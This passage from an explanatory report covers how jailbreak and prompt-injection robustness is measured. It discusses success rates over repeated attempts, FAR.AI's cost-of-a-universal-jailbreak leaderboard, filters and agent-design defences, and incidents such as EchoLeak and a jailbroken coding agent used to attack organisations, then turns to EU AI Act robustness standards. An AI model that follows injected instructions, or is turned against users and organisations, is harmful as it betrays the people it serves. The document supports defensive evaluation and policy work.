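A persistent attacker can therefore be more likely than not to succeed even when the success rate per attempt looks negligible. Newer models still have rates of about this size. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which ran the competition, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt becomes 76% over 100 attempts.

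But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose an attacker picks one of 100 targets at random, and attacks always succeed against one of the targets and never against the other 99. The chance of at least one success is 1% after the first attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts on the same target.

Real results lie between the two cases. CAISI repeated its attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks were evidently much harder for the attacker than others.

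The competition shows the same thing. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. The formula would overstate the risk for a company whose use of the model resembled one of those 24 scenarios and understate it for one whose use resembled one of the other 13.

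Testers can report very different figures for the same contest. Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a 100% attack success rate for an earlier Gray Swan competition, although only one chat in 25 led to a violation. The first figure evidently measures whether anyone ever succeeded, and the second measures the share of individual chats that did. Both are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a supplier is quoting.

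### FAR.AI's measure of cost

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates what a successful attack costs, so it doesn't have to choose a number of attempts. Its leaderboard, announced in July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), covers universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI defines these as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for new questions.

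The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI used software to combine the building blocks of known jailbreaks into many new ones and try them on four models under the same conditions. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. The cost of a universal jailbreak is the average amount an attacker would spend on random search before finding one.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
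|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 |

The $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

For the two strongest models, the figure is a statistical lower bound. In a simplified example with invented prices, testing one combination costs $40. If one in 100 works, finding one that works costs $4,000 on average. If none of 1,000 works, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the average cost is at least about $13,000. Testing 2,000 without success would double the bound, even though the model is the same. The $14,000 therefore partly reflects how much FAR.AI tested, and the leaderboard can't show which of the two models is harder to break.

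One advantage of measuring cost rather than success rate is that cost reflects the benefit of closing attackers' accounts. Suppose 1% of attempts on model A succeed and each attempt costs two cents, so a success costs $2 on average. On model B, 5% of attempts succeed, but the provider closes an account after ten suspicious prompts, and a new account costs $20. Each account then has a 40% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs 2.5 accounts on average and spends about $50. Attacks on B succeed more often, but each success costs about 25 times as much.

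A cost estimate also helps a government judge whether an attacker could afford the attack. The estimate can be too high if a jailbreak has already been published, because the next attacker can use it for free. FAR.AI found some of the building blocks on public forums in about 15 minutes. Expert guidance also raised the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models about tenfold, so an estimate based on random search overstates what an expert would have to spend. FAR.AI warns that its figures depend on its own tools and aren't market prices.

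Neither measure shows how much harm a successful attack would do. A jailbreak that yields mild insults can have the same success rate and price as one that yields a working weapon design. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating each jailbreak by what it enables, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. Security teams already rate software flaws by severity similarly. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each task separately, because sending a harmless email to a stranger is a much smaller problem than running a malicious program.

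### Safety training

Developers mostly try to improve these scores by training the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The usual validation is to run the same attacks on the old and new models. In the follow-up to the competition, the saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time.

This probably overstates the improvement. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody there had designed an attack for it. CAISI's 11% for Claude also came from tests with old attacks, and it didn't last.

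Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Meta trained SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which were generally easier to hijack than the leading closed ones. The competition didn't include the same model without this training, so the result doesn't prove that the training failed. A fair test would give attackers equal time on both versions without telling them which was which.

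A model is less useful when it refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. ARIA and Singapore's Starter Kit check for such refusals, but AILuminate and the competition don't, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score in either of those two.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing every request. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Developers can still choose how to balance harmful answers against unnecessary refusals, and a buyer may not be able to see that choice in a single combined score.

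### Input and output filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model. In the best-documented example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 software-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

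Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model in February 2025. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters stopped most ready-made attacks in the automated test, but some determined people got past them in the public challenge.

The filters increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. If it also received 100 harmful requests a day, it would refuse at least 38 more harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. That may well be worth it to block help with biological weapons but not to block mild insults, so it makes sense to use strict filters only for the most dangerous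 subjects.

FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best models on its leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences, which can include training, filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The leaderboard tests each product as a whole, so it can't show how much each layer contributes. To measure that, a developer would have to repeat the attacks with one layer switched off at a time.

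### Limits on what an agent may do

Training and filters are meant to keep a model from being fooled. Developers can also limit the damage a fooled agent can do. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it can't email the company's accounts to a stranger, even if a message instructs it to. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such measures because some attacks worked on many models in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests a weakness that better training of one model won't remove.

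*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more flexible design. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that the security rules forbid. An email can supply an address or a date but can't add a step to the plan.

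The security comes from the design rather than a model's judgement, so it doesn't depend on a list of attacks. It resembles the certificates for image classifiers in this respect, and it is similarly limited because it covers only what the rules cover. If a rule permits the agent to email anyone in the address book, an attacker in the address book can still receive data. An email's text could also put false information into an otherwise legitimate summary.

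In AgentDojo, the protected agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. Such a design does not easily handle tasks in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do, such as "do whatever this message asks". Companies often ask the user to approve risky actions instead. That preserves more of the agent's abilities, but a user who gets 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

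### Evidence from real use

Bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report weaknesses, resemble real attacks more closely than benchmarks do. Figueroa (2025), in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*, discusses which models are hardest to jailbreak, a year after the company 0DIN opened its bounty programme. Such rankings are weak evidence of how well models resist criminals, because bounty hunters choose targets based on the rewards, and a count of their successes means little without the number of attempts. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the subject.

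Participants in public challenges also may not resemble real attackers. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) describes the contest as a way to educate people in a safe yet realistic setting. The third-prize winner worked on training language models and reported learning a lot from reading about the defences.

Reported incidents show that such attacks are possible outside tests. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could have allowed an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no affected customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken its programming agent, Claude Code, and used it to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few of them.

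In the first case, researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it. The second was a real attack, but it doesn't establish a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many other groups tried and failed or succeeded unnoticed. Successful injections are particularly easy to miss. The competition rewarded attacks that left no sign in the agent's final answer, and real attackers also have reason to hide their attacks.

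No published study appears to have compared any of these scores with how often attacks succeed on deployed models. AILuminate's scores can't be used for this because its models are anonymous. The competition and the FAR.AI leaderboard name their models, so a provider could compare its models' scores with the number of confirmed jailbreaks or injections per million conversations. The provider would need to search for successful attacks equally hard on every model, because closer monitoring finds more of them and would make a model look less robust.

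Even good records could be misleading, because attackers choose their targets. FAR.AI expects attackers refused by one model to try others. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a crime. If they all start with a model that is easy to break, it will have hundreds of successful attacks and a well-defended rival almost none, and the test scores will seem to predict the difference very well. But if the weak model disappears, the same people will attack the rival, and its low rate of successful attacks from the year before will be a poor forecast. Providers would therefore have to record attempts as well as successes, and share the figures with one another or with a regulator.

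## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its standards

Companies seldom share records of their systems' failures unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some of these records for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 also requires these systems to be robust before they can be put on the EU market.

A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent check under EU safety law, such as an MRI scanner, or a safety component of such a product. General-purpose language models have their own rules, so Article 15 applies to a chatbot only if a company builds it into a high-risk system.

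### What the article requires

High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. The article doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose.

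The Act deals with deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data, mainly under cybersecurity. Engineers usually use "robustness" for both a face recognition system's accuracy in poor light and its resistance to a printed pattern that hides a face, but the Act treats the second as cybersecurity.

"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that it refers to how well a system performs its intended task, not the share of correct answers. Their example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also 99.8% accurate. That app would also pass a test of stability, because blurring the image would not change its answer. Providers must therefore list the metrics they used, justify them,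 and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people.

### Who checks, and from when

In most cases the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, assesses its own system and documents the result. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official standards or substitute specifications from the European Commission. National authorities can investigate any high-risk system once it is on sale.

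Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €300 million, since 3% of that is only €9 million.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

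The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the standards' readiness, but the final law sets fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The robustness requirement will therefore apply in December 2027 even if no robustness standard exists by then.

Systems already on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption could cover some of the systems most exposed to distribution shift. For example, a hiring tool trained on applications from 2022 may get worse because its design stays the same while jobs and applicants change.

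### How a standard creates a presumption

EU product laws usually set broad requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A joint committee drafts each standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. If the Commission is satisfied with the finished standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

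From then on, authorities presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but must then justify their methods. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority with evidence that a system fails in use can still act against it.

The quality of a harmonised robustness standard is very important because every provider that passes its tests gains a legal advantage, even if those tests don't predict failures in use. If the same tests were in a voluntary toolkit, a buyer could ignore the scores.

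The standards process has attracted criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted in a letter that the Commission had denied responsibility for the process and its outcomes. She found this hard to reconcile with recent court decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November she called on the Commission to ensure more openness.

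### The robustness standard is still at an early stage

The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2. In February 2026 it was about to send a finished working version to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

By July the plan had changed. Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), titles Part 2 "Transparency" and contains no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August the committee began two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. The German standards body, DIN, lists Part 5 in *AI trustworthiness framework* and Part 4 in a separate entry.

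DIN's register lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but that title is probably outdated. The summary beneath it describes a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in another register, has the same summary under the title "Transparency". The draft is therefore unlikely to explain how to test robustness.

The registers give no reason for the split, but it matches the Commission's request, in which accuracy and robustness are separate areas, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The robustness draft isn't public because the committee's unfinished projects are confidential. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's entry, Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier combined draft to explain how to choose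 and validate metrics and what to document, but to let providers decide what performance is acceptable.

The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025, and its second, which a presentation by the Council of the EU gives as August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, EN 18286 on quality management. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so it can't create a presumption that a system is robust.

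EN 18286 gives an idea of how long Part 5 might take. Its enquiry opened in late 2025, drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough votes, and the standard came out about a year after the enquiry opened. If Part 5 took as long, its enquiry would have to start around the end of 2026 for the standard to be ready by December 2027. Part 5 could be quicker if its draft passes the first time, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on certain AI standards after a positive enquiry.

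The drawback of the shortcut is that the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. For example, an engineer might point out that a draft robustness test ignores changes of camera. If the draft passes anyway, providers could gain a presumption of conformity from a test with a known gap.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. Its enquiry began in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, so rules for resisting attacks may be ready before rules for coping with ordinary changes in the data.

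### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Until Part 5 appears, the nearest thing to an official guide is ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report from 2021, which CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) adopted for Europe. It sorts methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from a reference result on unchanged data, and count the system as robust if the drop is small enough.
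- Formal methods prove that a property holds, as verifiers did for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, but they depend on restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, much as NIST's ARIA does when annotators assess conversations.

A statistical test can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the metric. Suppose a shop tests a shoplifting detector on 1,000 video clips, 20 of which show a theft. In good light it finds 18 thefts and raises 30 false alarms. In dim light it finds 10 thefts and raises 22 false alarms. Its recall, the share of thefts it finds, falls from 90% to 50%, but its accuracy is 96.8% both times, so it appears perfectly robust to dim light if the shop measures only accuracy. Part 1 lists both metrics, and the provider has to decide which matters.

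Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods and was still a draft in BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (February 2026). The whole series concerns neural networks. Systems that use decision trees, such as the revised Epic sepsis model, can also fail at a new site, but their providers would have to adapt the guidance.

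None of the three parts gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A provider can cite them in its technical documentation, but must still convince an authority that its chosen test and pass mark were appropriate.

### One standard for every use?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single general standard can settle what robustness requires. ISO/IEC 24029-1 defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. Weaker definitions, such as requiring that small input changes cause only small output changes, don't specify what counts as small or which outputs matter.

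One approach separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". A provider first decides which aspect of performance must stay stable. For example, a video filter for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, and a shop may accept false alarms from its theft detector. The provider then identifies the changes the system is likely to face, which depend on its use, its data and the kind of model.

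Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first tested a classifier of kidney cancer slides against six attacks, each at three strengths. The second trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured performance with the AUC, but a hospital could infer little from a good result in one about how the same classifier would have done in the other.

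They propose several layers. A general standard would define terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant changes, their causes and possible remedies. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could suggest additions. The repository would link to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Staff could update the repository as new attacks appear, without revising a whole standard.

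This would help a provider who doesn't know where to start. The Commission's request supports part of the argument, since it calls for standards to offer at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing among them. But field-specific standards would take years. The committee already had 35 standards under development in July 2026, and it has struggled to finish the general ones. Providers who suggest tests for the repository would also have an incentive to choose ones that their own products pass.

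The two medical studies are weaker evidence for separate rules than Tamponi and colleagues suggest. Their tests differed partly because the researchers asked different questions. A hospital that buys either the kidney classifier or the X-ray classifier will probably have different scanners and patients from those in the training data, so both products should be tested on data from a new site.

A general standard could therefore set some minimum requirements without fixing a pass mark for every use. For example, it could require every provider to:

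- write down the robustness claim, including the pass mark, before running the test
- test on data from at least one place or period that the training data doesn't cover
- report the number of test cases and the margin of error
- report the conditions and groups of people for which the system did worst
- repeat the test after a significant change to the system or its use

Such rules matter most when providers assess themselves, because a provider that designs its own test can choose easy changes and a low pass mark. But companies might treat the minimum as sufficient. A bank's credit model could meet all five requirements with a test on last year's applicants and still fail in a recession. The standard would have to make clear that providers who meet the minimum must still analyze the risks of the particular use.

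### From legal text to a list of checks

Some researchers have tried to turn the Act into a checklist without waiting for the standards. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, group its obligations under 11 headings and match each with concrete checks. These are the seven under robustness and safety:

| Check | What an assessor looks for |
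|---|---|
| Stress testing | Tests with extreme loads or unusual cases |
| Drift detection | Monitoring for changes in the data, and tests of how the system behaves under them |
| Chaos engineering | Faults introduced on purpose in a realistic setting |
| Backup components | Spare parts of the system that take over after a failure |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to find weaknesses |
| Human fallback | A way to hand control to a person |
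| Calibration | Confidence scores that match how often the model is right |

Under the last check, for instance, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Most of the checks come from an auditing manual and other non-binding sources, because the Act is not specific enough. Buscemi and colleagues are applying their full list to a system by the Swedish truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network.

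The list makes it harder to forget a whole category of risk, but a company can satisfy several of the checks just by running a test, whatever the result. Suppose attackers get past one company's system in two of 100 attempts and past another's in 60. Both companies would satisfy the red-teaming check, because the list sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive or binding, so an assessor could add thresholds for a particular use.

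### What auditors say they need

An auditor also has to judge whether the test results justify the provider's claim. Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a framework for such audits should contain. They found 2,890 records in the research literature, kept the 74 that met their criteria for relevance and quality, and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement.

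The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirement in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. By the researchers' criteria, 41 requirements had strong support and the other two had support. The practitioners also wrote 586 substantive comments, which led to a 44th requirement, about components and suppliers outside the company's control, that nobody has rated yet. The addition is sensible because a system can fail after an outside supplier updates its software, even if the company has changed nothing.

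The survey measured professional opinion, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. Practitioners may readily agree that an audit should document its limits or define its scope, since agreeing in a survey doesn't commit them to anything. On average, each practitioner agreed with about 35 of the 43 requirements, so the results don't show which ten an auditor with a week to spare should put first. The large number of ratings also makes the result look more certain than it is, because they came from only 128 people.

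Researchers could test the requirements directly by planting known weaknesses in several systems, as SoundnessBench does with small networks, and giving the systems to two groups of auditors, only one of which uses the requirements. If that group found more of the weaknesses in the same time, that would be good evidence that the requirements help. A longer study could check whether systems that passed such audits later failed less often.

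### Evidence from systems in use

The Act doesn't explicitly require providers to show that their test results predict performance in use, though some of its provisions come close to requiring this. Before sale, providers must test each system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and suited to its purpose. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect them. These expected levels are forecasts, which anyone with adequate records of the system's performance in use can check.

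Those records could come from two duties that begin after sale. Under Article 72, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them too. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, most of this reporting stays under the separate medical-device rules.

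Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use. In tests with background noise, the software ranked 2% of urgent calls as non-urgent, and the company gives this figure in its instructions. During the first year, control rooms receive 5,000 urgent calls and later find that the software ranked 180 of them as non-urgent. The error rate in use is 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1% to 4.1%, so the test clearly underestimated it. If an authority had such figures for several competing products, it could check whether the tests had ranked the products correctly.

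Incident reports alone wouldn't be enough for this, because they don't show how many calls the software handled. The reporting duty also covers only serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a system's accuracy slowly fell from 95% to 88%, the provider might have nothing to report, although its own monitoring should detect the decline.

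For many high-risk uses, nobody can observe whether the system was right. An employer that follows a hiring tool's advice never learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job, and a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. A provider could find out by having people review a random sample of the rejections, or by persuading some of its customers to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system rejected.

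The provider also collects and analyses most of the monitoring data itself, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of carmakers who supply their own evidence to Euro NCAP. Authorities could reduce this problem by requiring all providers of the same kind of system to count errors with one common metric, the one used in the test before sale, and to report how often customers used the system. The committee has only just begun to write Part 5 of the standard, so it could specify the metric there.
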